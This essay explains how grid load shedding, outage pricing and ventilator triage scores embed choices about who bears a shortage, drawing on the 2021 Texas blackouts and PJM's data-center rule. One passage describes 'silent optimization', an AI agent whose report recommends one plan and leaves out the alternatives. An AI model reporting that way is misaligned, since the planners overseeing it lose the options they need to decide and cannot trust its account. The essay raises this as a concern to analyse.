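# Recognizing When an Optimization Task Has Become a Political Decision About Who Bears the Burden

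## What turns an optimization task into a political decision?

Mathematical optimization is a family of methods for picking the best option out of many. Someone states a goal as a number, lists the possible decisions, and specifies the limits they must respect. A computer then searches for the decisions that make the number as large or as small as possible. Grid operators use these methods to run power plants, and transport agencies use them to plan routes and timetables. Hospitals and transplant networks rank patients with scoring rules that work in much the same way. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) dates the prominence of optimization to the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union worked out large policies on limited budgets, from wood production to the allocation of air forces.

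AI agents now do a growing share of optimization work. These systems are built on language models, take instructions in plain language, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most of the tasks look like engineering, and many are only that, but some also determine which neighborhood loses power, who waits longer for an organ, or whose street carries the traffic.

### One shortage, three workable answers

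Consider a small invented grid with two zones, North and South. Each draws 40 megawatts (MW). North has 10,000 households and South has 20,000, so an average household uses 4 kilowatts in the North and 2 in the South. Going without power costs people in the North $9 for every kilowatt-hour they miss, and people in the South $6. One evening supply falls short. To keep the whole system from collapsing, the operator has to disconnect 30 MW of demand for four hours, which comes to 120,000 kilowatt-hours. Engineers call this load shedding. (Real blackouts involve hospitals, protective relays and lines that nobody can split neatly; the example leaves all that out.)

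The operator must decide how much power to cut in each of the two zones. The constraint, which every acceptable solution must meet, is that the cuts total at least 30 MW. The operator must also choose an objective function, the quantity the optimizer maximizes or minimizes. The operator could reasonably minimize the dollar loss or the household-hours without power, or could drop both and split the cut equally.

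| Rule | Cut in North | Cut in South | Households without power | Dollar loss | Household-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least dollar loss | 0 MW | 30 MW | 15,000 | $720,000 | 60,000 |
| Fewest household-hours | 30 MW | 0 MW | 7,500 | $1,080,000 | 30,000 |
| Equal split | 15 MW | 15 MW | 11,250 | $900,000 | 45,000 |

All three plans keep the grid running, but they differ in incidence, meaning who bears the burden. The first cuts power to three quarters of households in the South and none in the North, the second does the reverse, and the third cuts power to 37.5 percent of households in each zone.

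Better meters would make the figures in each column more accurate, but the operator would still have to decide which column to prioritize. Each objective also contains weights, which set how much one person's loss counts against another's, even if nobody writes them down. Counting household-hours gives every household the same weight. If the operator counts dollars instead, an hour without power counts as $36 for a household in the North and $12 for one in the South, so one household losing power in the North counts as much as three in the South.

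To add both kinds of loss together, an operator needs a trade-off price of λ dollars per household-hour. Each megawatt-hour cut in the North causes losses of $9,000 and 250 household-hours, while each one cut in the South causes losses of $6,000 and 500 household-hours. The two are equally bad when 9,000 + 250λ = 6,000 + 500λ, which gives λ = $12. Below $12 the optimizer cuts power only in the South, and above $12 it cuts power only in the North. The physical properties of the grid don't determine whether λ should be $8 or $20.

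A weighted sum of this kind will never single out the equal split, which is only one of many ties at exactly $12. Anyone who wants an equal split has to add it as a constraint. Laufer and colleagues call this a values-driven constraint, and *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) builds one. The paper argues that physically optimal shedding plans can still concentrate interruptions in particular regions. It proposes a Gini coefficient for the grid, which measures how unevenly the cuts fall across connection points, and adds it to the power-flow model as an equity constraint.

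The choice of objective matters in the same way when utilities shut off power to prevent wildfires. *Managing Wildfire Risk and Promoting Equity through Optimal Configuration of Networked Microgrids* (2023) compares three objectives: total unserved demand, total vulnerability of the people affected, and demand weighted by vulnerability. The second gives large consumers no priority for using more power. The stated reason is that income can skew consumption in either direction, since richer households may own more devices but also more efficient ones.

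Even deciding which options to include requires a judgment. The example assumes that the operator can only choose zones. The model leaves out paying a factory to shut down for the evening or asking everybody to turn off the air conditioning, so no optimizer will find those options. Laufer and colleagues point out that fixing the options in advance also avoids the question of who is in control and whether they should be.

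### Technical, distributive and political choices

Suppose the operator's first plan cuts 20 MW in each zone because a transformer setting restricts imports. An engineer then finds a setting that reduces the cut to 15 MW in each zone, so 3,750 more households keep their power. This choice is technical because the new plan is better for some people and worse for no one, and an agent that finds such a plan should take it.

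Once no such improvement remains, the operator has reached the Pareto frontier, the set of solutions in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Every division of exactly 30 MW between North and South is on this frontier. Choosing among these divisions is a distributive decision, a choice among workable solutions that differ in who gains and who loses.

A distributive decision is also political when it binds people who reasonably disagree about it and no technical fact settles it. Many distributive decisions are not political in this sense. If one line in the South feeds a hospital whose backup generator has failed, hardly anyone would object to sparing that line, even though someone else would lose power instead. If two streets are alike in every relevant way, a coin toss can decide between them. The choice between North and South, however, is political.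 A resident of the South can reasonably think that 30,000 extra household-hours without power is too much to accept for a saving of $360,000, and a shopkeeper in the North can reasonably think the opposite, without either being mistaken about the grid.

An economist might defend the dollar rule by pointing out that its savings could pay for the harm it does. Compared with the equal split, cutting only the South costs the South another $360,000 and saves the North $540,000. If the North paid the South $400,000, both zones would come out ahead, and the choice would become more technical again. But this works only if the North actually pays, the money reaches the households that lost power, and the dollar figures capture what those households lost. Without the payment, the South is still worse off, even though the North could have compensated it. Using the equal split as the baseline is also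 a judgment about where the bargaining should start.

### How pricing an outage tends to steer it toward poorer people

Figures such as $9 and $6 come largely from surveys. Regulators call them the value of lost load, which SEM Committee's *Calculation of a single Value of Lost Load within the SEM* (2023), a paper for the all-island Irish electricity market, defines as the average amount consumers are willing to pay to avoid an additional period without power. In the Texas survey behind Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), each household read about an imaginary company selling backup power for a single outage and said whether it would buy at a stated fee. Depending on the answer, it might then be offered a higher or lower fee. Businesses estimated what the outage would cost them. For a four-hour outage, the values were $2,039 per megawatt-hour for homes, $8,064 for medium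 and large businesses and $253,454 for small businesses. The small-business figure is so high partly because losses are divided by electricity use, and small businesses use little electricity. An optimizer that minimized losses using these values would disconnect homes first.

Willingness to pay also measures ability to pay. A household with $50 left at the end of the month won't offer $100 for backup power, however badly it needs the refrigerator. Murphy and Kwoka (2024), in *Equity in Energy Resilience*, examine a related method that values lost time at lost wages. By this method, an eight-hour outage in the San Francisco Bay Area costs a worker in the bottom tenth of earners $60 and one in the top tenth $2,138. When a week of spoiled groceries is included, the poorer household loses 53 percent of its weekly budget and the richer one loses 23 percent. Murphy and Kwoka argue that planners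 who base investments on the dollar figures will favor wealthier neighborhoods.

Economists have long had a correction for this, which is to divide each person's willingness to pay by the ratio of their income to the average. Murphy and Kwoka trace the idea to work by Pearce in 1971. Suppose the average household income is $120,000 in the North and $60,000 in the South, and $80,000 across all 30,000 households. The adjustment turns the North's $9 into $6 and the South's $6 into $8, so the least-loss rule now cuts the North. Whether to make the adjustment is as much a distributive question as which region to cut.

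The strength of the tilt in practice is less clear than the wage example suggests, and the tilt can reverse. In national survey work for *ICE Calculator 2*, a US tool for estimating outage costs (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026), households earning under $50,000 would pay $49.31 to avoid a 24-hour outage, and those earning over $150,000 would pay $63.77. The gap is about 29 percent, far below a factor of 36. Electricity use also makes little difference. A household using 1,693 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $49.17, and one using 28,707 would pay $62.60. If each household's use is spread evenly over the year, that is roughly $10.60 per missed kilowatt-hour for the light user and $0.80 for the heavy one. So if poorer households use less power, an optimizer that counts dollars per kilowatt-hour may protect them, while one that counts dollars per household will still cut them first. In the invented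 grid, a flat loss of $24 an hour for every household would put the North at $6 per kilowatt-hour and the South at $12, and the cheapest plan would flip.

NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* found a similar oddity between seasons. Customers value uninterrupted power more in winter than in summer, but they use so much more of it in winter that the value per megawatt-hour is lower. NERA asks whether to stop quoting the figure per megawatt-hour at all.

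*How detailed value of lost load data impact power system reliability decisions* (Ovaere, Heylen and colleagues, 2016) simulates what happens when an operator acts on detailed prices. On a grid with five connection points, or nodes, it compares using a single value for all customers with using values that differ by node. With separate values, the operator saved about 3 percent of expected costs on British data, 11 percent on American data and 20 percent on Norwegian data. Almost all the cuts fell on one node, where 80 percent of demand was residential. On the British data, the average interruption time did not change, but the Gini coefficient rose from 0.70 to 0.82. The simulation separates homes from businesses but not rich from poor, so it is evidence about concentration more than about poverty. Ovaere and colleagues leave the balance between efficiency and equity to a regulator.

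Great Britain avoids part of the problem by using the same value for everybody, as Electricity North West's *VoLL 2 Customer Survey (Multiplier Effect) Key Findings Report* (2020) describes. If North and South had the same value, every division of the 30 MW between them would cost the same in dollars. Something else would then have to break the tie, and it could be as arbitrary as the order in which the lines appear in a file.

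### Is every ranking political?

Some argue that no ranking of people under scarcity is ever neutral. Moon and Guha (2026) formalize this view in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. They study two ways public agencies hand out scarce goods. In hierarchical prioritization, the agency ranks categories of people and serves the highest category in full before moving to the next. If the budget runs out partway through a category, everyone in that category has an equal chance of being served. In weighted prioritization, each category receives a fixed share of the budget. With budget *B*, category size *n*ᵢ and weight *w*ᵢ, the chance that a person in category *i* is served is the smaller of 1 and *w*ᵢ*B* / (*n*ᵢ Σ*w*ⱼ).

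The invented grid fits this scheme if the good is electricity. After the cut, 50 MW remain for 80 MW of demand. Ranking the North first gives the least-dollar plan, which serves all of the North's demand and 25 percent of the South's. Equal weights give the equal split, which serves 62.5 percent of the demand in each zone. If the shortage deepens until only 42 MW remain, the ranking serves 5 percent of the South's demand, and the ratio of the North's percentage to the South's rises from 4 to 20. Under equal weights, both zones get 52.5 percent and the ratio stays at 1.

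Moon and Guha are mainly interested in groups that the ranking never mentions. They took October 2024 shelter counts from a large North American city and gave families priority over single adults for permanent housing. The rule did not mention refugee claimants, but a larger share of them than of non-refugees lived in families. With housing for 5 percent of the shelter population, or 468 people, a refugee's chance of getting a home was 5.5 percent and a non-refugee's was 4.4 percent. A planner sees a gap of about one percentage point, while a non-refugee waiting for a home sees that refugees have a 26 percent better chance. Weights of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults, which Moon and Guha call arbitrary, reduced that advantage to 13 percent. They conclude that such disparities follow from deliberate, value-laden decisions about whom to put first.

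The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it proves less than the slogan "never neutral" implies, because a disparity is not necessarily an injustice. A city may have good reasons for housing children first, and a lottery that gave everybody equal odds would ignore need. Moon and Guha write that they do not want to delegitimize prioritization, and they concede that some people's needs are so acute that a lottery or a first-come-first-served queue may be ethically or politically unacceptable. Their model also covers only one round of allocation, with fixed weights and no reassignment of leftover places, while real agencies run several such systems at once.

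Others regard most optimization as ordinary work within delegated authority. No legislature can vote on every switch, so public bodies give operators a range of choices and hold them accountable for the results. That range, together with whatever the public body has already settled, is the operator's mandate. In Texas, for example, the state's Public Utility Commission asked for a study of what outages cost, and the grid operator, ERCOT, hired consultants to carry it out. During the study, the commission adopted an interim value of $25,000 per megawatt-hour for planning. In August 2024, after the survey results came in, ERCOT recommended about $35,000. An analyst who uses the adopted value to plan new power lines is applying the commission's judgment of what electricity is worth to Texans, which the commission made in public and can revise. If every such calculation had to go back for debate,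 very little would get built, and in an emergency the power would go out before the debate ended.

This is persuasive for choices that the mandate covers, so the mandate's scope matters. The interim Texas value was for planning only and was not used in wholesale market prices. It is also a system-wide average, so it can't be used to decide whether one neighborhood should lose power before another. An operator who used the Brattle survey's separate values for homes and businesses to rank neighborhoods would be making a choice that the commission had not made.

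So the two camps can agree about the arithmetic and still disagree about authority. If every ranking produces losers, an agent that stopped whenever someone lost would never finish anything. The agent needs a way to spot choices that burden one group to benefit another and that nobody with authority has settled. It also needs to know what would make a procedure for settling those choices legitimate, so that even the people who lose have reason to accept the result.

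### What an AI agent adds

For decades, engineers have written objectives that contain unstated distributive choices. With an agent, the person responsible may never write the objective. *ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) pairs 12,000 plain-language requests about power flow with the changes each requires to a standard grid model and with working code, and adds 121 expert-annotated test cases. It aims to let language models rewrite objectives and constraints in near real time as conditions change. An operator who asked such a system to minimize losses from the shortage could get the first row of the table or the second, depending on how the model interpreted "losses."

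Some designs give the language model a narrower role. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration for Real-Time Optimal Power Flow* (2026), the model turns operators' verbal requirements into feedback for training another system, and the basic goal is still to minimize operating cost. This limits how far the model can redefine success, but it doesn't address who bears the burden if minimizing cost was already the contested objective.

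*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a public health task built on data from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that sends preventive care messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can make only a limited number of live calls each week. A language model reads a description of the desired outcome and writes a complete reward function, the formula that determines how much each mother's engagement counts and therefore who gets a call.

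Small differences in the formula can change who benefits. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) gives two ways to code a request to prioritize people with one trait and people with another. One formula rewards only people who have both traits. The other rewards people with either and counts those with both twice. Both are defensible readings of the request, but they send the calls to different people. When Verma and colleagues tested an earlier system that left the selection to the language model, it picked formulas from very different parts of the Pareto frontier, sometimes clearly favoring one of the two groups. Other times its formulas were not on the frontier at all, which is a technical failure. A request to prioritize people with low incomes also reduced the benefit going to highly educated people, whom the request had not mentioned. Verma and colleagues note that the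 user might be unaware of this.

Their remedy is to have the language model propose formulas and a separate component make the final selection, using a rule the user picks for combining the groups' interests. The options include the highest total score, the highest product of scores, and the highest score for the worst-off group. The three plans for North and South tie on total score at 1.25 when each zone is scored by the share of its demand that stays connected. The equal split has both the highest product and the highest score for the worst-off zone. Somebody still has to pick the rule, but it is now a visible, named setting.

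Speed makes review harder. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) starts from the observation that exact optimization can be computationally demanding under time pressure, and trains a language model to propose plans quickly. Existing grid-analysis tools then check each proposal before anyone acts on it. This is a sensible safeguard against overloaded lines, but all three plans for North and South would pass such a check because they all keep the grid within its limits.

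The agent may also be the only party that sees the alternatives. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) presents AgentiGrid, which runs many grid scenarios in parallel, processes the outputs and writes a report in ordinary language. A planner who reads only that report knows only about the options it includes. If it recommends the $720,000 plan and leaves out the other two, the result is silent optimization, in which the model makes a distributive choice without disclosing that there was one to make. The planner may well approve the plan, since nothing in the report gives a reason to hesitate. AgentiGrid also has a display for several objectives at once, which could show the $720,000 plan beside the one that leaves half as many households without power.

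## Who loses power when a grid operator has to cut supply?

In the North and South example, one operator decided who would lose power. On a real grid, that decision passes from a regional operator to local utilities and then to the engineers who maintain each utility's list of circuits, and each of them decides part of the outcome.

### From the shortfall to the dark street

Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as people use, second by second. When too many plants fail, an operator first draws on reserves and calls on customers who have agreed to use less. If that isn't enough, it orders load shedding.

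Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, had to cut supply in February 2021. *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* (Skibell and Lee, 2021) reconstructs what happened in Austin. A snowstorm arrived on the evening of February 14, and by the next morning power plants around the state were failing, some because they had frozen. Between 1 and 2 a.m. on February 15, ERCOT began ordering utilities to cut customers off. ERCOT officials later said that without those cuts the whole grid could have gone down and taken weeks to restore.

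ERCOT orders each utility to cut a number of megawatts based on its share of peak demand. The utility then chooses which circuits to switch off. Circuits are local lines that each carry power to hundreds of customers and often cross ZIP code boundaries. The utility skips those that feed hospitals, emergency call centers, water plants and other critical sites, which Texas law requires it to protect. It normally rotates the outages among the remaining circuits, so that one group gets its power back as another loses it.

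Rotation broke down because a large cut had to fall entirely on the circuits that were not exempt. If a utility is ordered to cut a share *s* of its demand, and a share *e* of that demand is on exempt circuits, then a fraction *s*/(1 − *e*) of the remaining demand is without power at any moment. With a 20 percent cut and 10 percent of demand exempt, a household on the rotation loses power for a little over five hours a day. With the same cut and 40 percent exempt, it loses power for eight hours, so the same order can affect customers of two utilities quite differently. With a 60 percent cut and 40 percent exempt, the fraction reaches 1, and every circuit on the rotation stays off for as long as the order lasts.

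Many Texas utilities came so close to that limit that they cut power to some neighborhoods and did not restore it until the crisis ended. Outages in Austin peaked on the morning of February 16, when 219,000 of the city utility's 512,000 customers had no power.

### How a list of hospitals becomes a map of neighborhoods

Exempting a hospital from power cuts protects every customer on its circuit. If the hospital draws 3 MW on a 10 MW circuit, the homes and shops that draw the other 7 MW keep their power too. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant whom Skibell and Lee interviewed, described these neighbors as "essentially freeloading." Silverstein added that circuits without critical sites tend to have more low-income residents, and that the pattern appeared to be statewide.

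In the ZIP code that covers downtown Austin, 8 percent of customers lost power in 2021. In two ZIP codes of neighboring East Austin, historically home to low-income Black and Latino residents, between 62 and 77 percent did. Natasha Harper-Madison, who represented the area on the city council, traced its shortage of critical infrastructure to segregation, which a 1928 council ordinance had made official by creating a "Negro District" east of downtown. On this account, nobody at the utility needed to consider race for the outages to follow this pattern, because the exemption rule protected the areas where earlier officials had put hospitals and fire stations.

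Across the utility's whole territory, however, Skibell and Lee found no statistically significant correlation between income and outages in the same data. Wealthy suburbs on the city's southern fringes had some of its highest outage rates, from 89 to 100 percent. In some ZIP codes with hospitals, more than half of customers still lost power. The data cover a single morning, so they don't show whether a customer lost power for four hours or four days.

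Exempting a hospital from power cuts is easy to defend. The utility could have made different decisions about how many of the hospital's neighbors are also exempt, but that depends on equipment. Smaller circuits would let an operator protect the hospital without protecting everyone around it. Smart meters could in principle disconnect homes one at a time, but Joshua Rhodes, a grid researcher at the University of Texas, said that the systems behind them could process only a couple of thousand requests a day, when the crisis called for millions. An optimizer working on the existing circuits would treat their boundaries as an engineering constraint, so even in its best plan, whether a home could lose power would depend on which circuit it was on.

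Utility managers still had some discretion. Allen Nye, the chief executive of Oncor, which runs the power lines in Dallas, told legislators that executives had instructions to handle the cuts evenhandedly, and that outages affected the city's historically Black south side and historically white north side about equally. Oncor had no breakdown by ZIP code that would let anyone check this. The utilities serving Houston and San Antonio declined to release neighborhood figures.

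### What the satellites recorded

With so little data from utilities, researchers looked for evidence elsewhere. The outages were large enough to see from orbit. *Disaster Response and Equity*, from the National Center for Disaster Preparedness, reports that about 70 percent of Texans lost power at some point that week, for an average of 42 hours in total, and that the storm killed 246 people, nearly two thirds of them through extreme cold. Early reporting, such as The New York Times' *Texas Blackouts Hit Minority Neighborhoods Especially Hard* (2021), relied on local groups, who said that Acres Homes, a mostly Black and Latino part of Houston, was among the first neighborhoods to lose power.

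The research group e-GUIDE produced the first statewide figures. *Frozen Out*, the UMass Amherst press release announcing them, reported that areas with a high minority share had a 47 percent chance of an outage, about four times the 11 percent chance in predominantly white areas. Income was not strongly correlated with blackouts.

Two years later the journal version lowered the figure. Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, put the ratio at 1.5 to 3. Their method compares how bright each patch of Texas looked on the four storm nights with how bright it had looked over the previous 13 months. The patches, or pixels, are about 450 meters across. The researchers threw out cloudy pixels and moonlit nights and corrected for snow, which reflects so much light that the storm images at first came out twice as bright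 as normal. For each pixel they then computed a z-score:

*z* = (storm brightness − normal average) / normal standard deviation

A pixel counted as dark if its score fell below −1.6. The researchers chose that threshold because it best reproduced the outage totals that utilities reported for each county. Finally, they matched the dark pixels to census block groups, which in Texas usually hold fewer than 2,000 people.

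The method did well where it could be checked against independent data. In Austin, its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the utility's own ZIP code counts. In Houston, where a company had more than 10,000 voltage sensors, 89 percent of the areas the method marked as dark were in fact without power, though it missed about a quarter of the areas that lost power. Most of its weaknesses come from the satellite, which passes once a night. The method can't measure how long an outage lasted and does poorly in thinly populated areas, and clouds hid a fifth of the pixels on all four nights.

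In the unadjusted averages, 18 to 19 percent of people in predominantly white areas lost power, compared with 33 percent in areas with the largest minority share, a ratio of about 1.8. The press release reported a wider gap, with a lower figure for white areas and a higher one for minority areas. The averages for different income groups were all between 22 and 24 percent. Higher income was linked to more interruptions only in the regressions, which hold other factors constant. In the regressions, race made little difference in poor areas but a large difference in rich ones. The predicted chance of losing power was 30 to 35 percent in the wealthiest white areas and 70 to 80 percent in the wealthiest areas with high minority shares. "Minority areas were up to three times as likely to lose power" is therefore mainly a finding about prosperous minority neighborhoods, though most readers wouldn't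 take it that way.

Studies using other methods agree more about race than about income. Flores, McBrien and colleagues (2022), in the *Journal of Exposure Science and Environmental Epidemiology*, tested the early reports with hourly outage records for Texas counties. They found racial and ethnic disparities in exposure but no socioeconomic or medical ones. The test is coarse because a Texas county can hold millions of people, but it doesn't depend on satellites. Grineski, Collins and colleagues, in *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages*, used a telephone survey in which Black respondents, renters and people with children reported longer outages. A University of Houston survey that Shah and colleagues cite found a much smaller gap in whether people lost power at all, with 72 percent of Black and Latino respondents and 66 percent of white respondents losing it.

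Findings for Harris County, which includes Houston, conflict. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* identified 106 of the county's 786 census tracts as badly hit, based on how low activity there had dropped. Those tracts had a median household income of $40,853, compared with $56,429 for the county, and higher Black and Hispanic shares of the population. Shah and colleagues saw no clear pattern within the county. The two measures differ, since people may leave a cold house or stay in it for reasons that have little to do with whether the power is on, and poorer households had fewer ways to keep going without it. I would put more weight on the racial disparity, which appears in nearly every dataset, than on any claim about income.

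### Cut on purpose, or broken by the storm?

A dark pixel doesn't show why the lights are off. The utility may have opened a switch on ERCOT's order, ice may have brought down a local line, or the residents may have gone to stay with relatives. Only the first is an allocation decision. Shah and colleagues describe the interruptions as largely the result of load shedding, but their data can't distinguish deliberate cuts from damage, and they don't give a causal explanation.

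The effect of race changes a good deal when the analysis compares block groups only with others in the same county. Part of the statewide gap therefore reflects which counties suffered most, which a utility choosing among its own circuits can't control. But a gap remained within counties. In one version of the model, the odds of an interruption rose about 1 percent for every 1 percent increase in the minority share.

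The other evidence concerns exemptions. Having a hospital, police station or similar site in a block group reduced the odds of an interruption by 16 percent, which Shah and colleagues consider too little to explain the disparity. This counts against Silverstein's account as a full explanation. But the test is imperfect because circuits don't follow census boundaries. A hospital's circuit may skip a house across the street and serve one a mile away. This mismatch would tend to make the effect of exemptions look smaller than it was.

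The evidence so far supports the claim that the burden fell unevenly by race, but it does not establish whether, or how much, the utilities' choices caused this. To settle that question, researchers would need each utility's switching log, showing which circuits it opened, when, and which ones it had ruled out beforehand.

### Writing fairness into the cut

An operator who wants a different distribution has to write it into the optimization problem, which can be done in several ways. Suppose a hypothetical utility rotates outages among three areas that each draw 20 MW, and it is ordered to cut 20 MW for six hours, so one area must be dark at any given time. An hour without power costs $80,000 in area A, $100,000 in B and $120,000 in C. Area A is poor, which is partly why its surveyed losses are low, and many of its residents rely on medical equipment at home. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the hours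 each area spends without power, the utility needs *a* + *b* + *c* = 6.

| Rule | Hours dark in A | In B | In C | Total loss | Above the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least dollar loss | 6 | 0 | 0 | $480,000 | – |
| No area dark more than 4 hours | 4 | 2 | 0 | $520,000 | 8% |
| No area dark more than 3 hours | 3 | 3 | 0 | $540,000 | 12.5% |
| Equal rotation | 2 | 2 | 2 | $600,000 | 25% |
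| Spare A | 0 | 6 | 0 | $600,000 | 25% |
| Spare A, nobody dark more than 3 hours | 0 | 3 | 3 | $660,000 | 37.5% |

Equal rotation is the simplest rule to explain to the public, and utilities already aim for it, but it gives up all the savings from cutting supply where losses are lowest. A study of a Lahore-style system found that equal rotation cost 29 percent more than the optimum. The extra cost depends on how much losses differ between areas, and would be zero if an hour without power caused the same loss everywhere.

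A cap limits how long any one area can go without power, and the optimizer minimizes cost within that limit. Tightening the cap from six hours to two gradually moves the plan from the cheapest one to the one where every area loses power for the same time. Caps are attractive because the early steps add little cost. Lowering the cap from six hours to four costs $40,000 and shortens area A's outage by a third.

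The operator can also attach a price to unfairness instead of a limit. In thousands of dollars, the problem becomes

minimize 80*a* + 100*b* + 120*c* + *μM*

where *M* is the longest outage in any area, in hours, and *μ* is a trade-off price, in thousands of dollars for each hour of *M*. Below *μ* = 20 the optimizer leaves A dark for all six hours. Between 20 and 60 it splits the outage between A and B, and above 60 it rotates equally. Now change the measure of unfairness from the longest outage to the gap between the longest and the shortest. The even split between A and B is then never the single best plan. The optimizer jumps straight from cutting only A to full rotation at *μ* = 20. Both measures sound like "fairness" in a project meeting, and an engineer could swap them without anyone noticing. On a real network, the first part of the formula is often the total load shed instead of a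 dollar figure. A fairer pattern may then require a larger total cut, since switching off some areas relieves an overloaded line better than switching off others.

Giving priority to vulnerable areas means allocating power by need. In the table, sparing A costs the same as equal rotation, so cost gives no reason to choose between them. Equal rotation cuts A's power for two hours, as it does for every other area, while priority spares A and cuts B's power for all six, so no plan satisfies both rules. Priority also requires a list of who counts as vulnerable, and listing whole areas can miss people, since C may have residents on home oxygen too.

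Even people who agree that the burden should be equal have to decide what to equalize. Equalizing dollar losses instead of hours would leave A dark for about 2.4 hours and C for about 1.6, because an hour without power costs less in A, according to the surveys. Equalizing hours over several years would spare the areas that lost power in the last storm. And if a fourth area is exempt because it shares a circuit with a hospital, "equal rotation" applies only to the other three.

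### May a grid operator put data centers first in line?

In 2026 these questions arose on the grid that PJM runs across 13 states and the District of Columbia, which serves the largest concentration of data centers in the world. PJM proposed a rule for who should lose power first, and the argument that followed was largely about whether PJM was allowed to make such a rule.

PJM was responding to a real shortage. It buys capacity in advance, paying power plants and others to promise to be available when demand peaks. In the August filing to its federal regulator, PJM (2026) forecast that peak load would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers. The auction for the year starting in June 2027 fell 6,623 MW short of the reliability requirement, and the next one fell 6,831 MW short. Both cleared at the maximum price the rules allow.

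An earlier attempt to give PJM more control had failed. Its independent market monitor had asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power, to establish that PJM could turn away large customers it couldn't serve reliably. FERC denied the complaint in March. RTO Insider reported that the commission said it expected further filings from PJM, including a plan for large customers to cut their power use when the system was under strain. The PJM board had announced that plan in January as "Connect and Manage." In a filing that month, PJM (2026) described it as an arrangement for large new customers that didn't bring their own generation.

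The August version, renamed Interim Resource Adequacy Service, covered sites with a peak load of 50 MW or more that came into service after June 1, 2027. A customer could avoid the rule by bringing enough new capacity to cover its own demand, or through a special procurement that PJM was planning. The other covered sites would have to reduce demand or switch to backup generators before PJM called on its existing pre-emergency programs. PJM would tell each local distribution company how many megawatts to cut, and the company would choose which customers to cut under plans approved by its state.

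PJM argued mainly that new data centers were causing the shortfall. It added that they could avoid the cuts by bringing supply, and that without the rule households would share the risk. PJM said such customers were not "similarly situated" to others and so formed a separate class. This mattered because federal law forbids undue discrimination between customers in the same position. PJM also pointed out that FERC had accepted comparable conditions for the Southwest Power Pool, another regional operator.

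The rule's cutoff date would exclude a 60 MW data center that opened in May 2027 but include an identical one that opened in July, even though both put the same strain on the grid at six o'clock on a winter evening. The date will seem reasonable to people who think newcomers should bear the burden of the shortage they create, but arbitrary to people who think equal loads should be treated equally. People could also dispute the 50 MW threshold on the same grounds.

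On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) describes state authority as the main objection and notes that FERC kept two small pieces. About ten days earlier, the commission had also frozen the special procurement, so customers lost that alternative too. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) says the outcome left the issue largely to the states.

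The ruling on authority is more striking because PJM had designed the plan to avoid that objection. It had left the choice of individual customers to distribution companies and states, and had described the plan as "cooperative federalism." But the plan still fixed which class of customer determined each area's share of the cuts and at what stage of an emergency the cuts would begin. The decision did not establish that cutting data centers first would be wrong. States that regulate their own retail service could still reach opposite decisions about whether to do so.

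In October 2025 the federal Energy Department used a rarely invoked power to make FERC consider new rules for connecting large customers. As White & Case explain, the department asserted that FERC has jurisdiction over those connections. The department can also act directly in an emergency, when section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows it to order temporary changes to how the power system runs. During a winter storm in January 2026 it used that power to let grid operators, including ERCOT, call on backup generators at data centers. Such an order avoids the choice of whose power to cut by making the data centers supply some of their own, but it expires with the emergency and leaves no standing rule.

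In a separate proceeding, FERC (2026) ordered PJM in June to justify its existing terms for large customers or propose new ones, and it sent similar orders to other regional operators. The operators responded on November 16. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, on customers bringing their own capacity, and on making costs transparent. These proposals deal mainly with how large customers join the grid. A faster review may bring new plants online sooner, but it doesn't determine whose power is cut if they come too late.

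PJM's thorough paperwork poses a problem for anyone automating this work. An AI agent asked in September to program the new order of cuts would have found exact definitions, a board's authorization and a filing of more than 120 pages in which PJM argued that the plan respected state authority. A careful agent would have noticed that approval was still pending, but it could not have learned from PJM's documents that FERC would find the choice was not PJM's to make.

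## What does a ventilator triage score decide besides who is likely to survive?

A ventilator breathes for patients who can't breathe well enough on their own. Hospitals normally have enough ventilators and provide them in order of arrival. US states and hospital systems have written crisis standards of care, which tell staff how to divide equipment, beds and treatment when an emergency leaves too few for everyone. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, report that all the US standards then abandon first come, first served and favor the patients most likely to survive. Choosing this rule involves medical judgment, but in practice it also means deciding how much age, chronic illness and a place in line should count.

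### From six organs to a place in line

Most of these plans estimate survival with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. Staff grade six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (failing). They use oxygen levels for the lungs, blood pressure for the circulation, creatinine for the kidneys, bilirubin for the liver, platelet count for the blood, and a test of responsiveness for the brain. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a lower score means a better outlook. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) point out in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* that doctors developed SOFA to monitor intensive care patients with sepsis, not to predict who would survive.

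The plans then turn points into priority bands. Miller and colleagues compared three widely imitated systems, in which patients in band 1 come first:

| SOFA score | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6–7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 9–11 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 12–14 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 15–24 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

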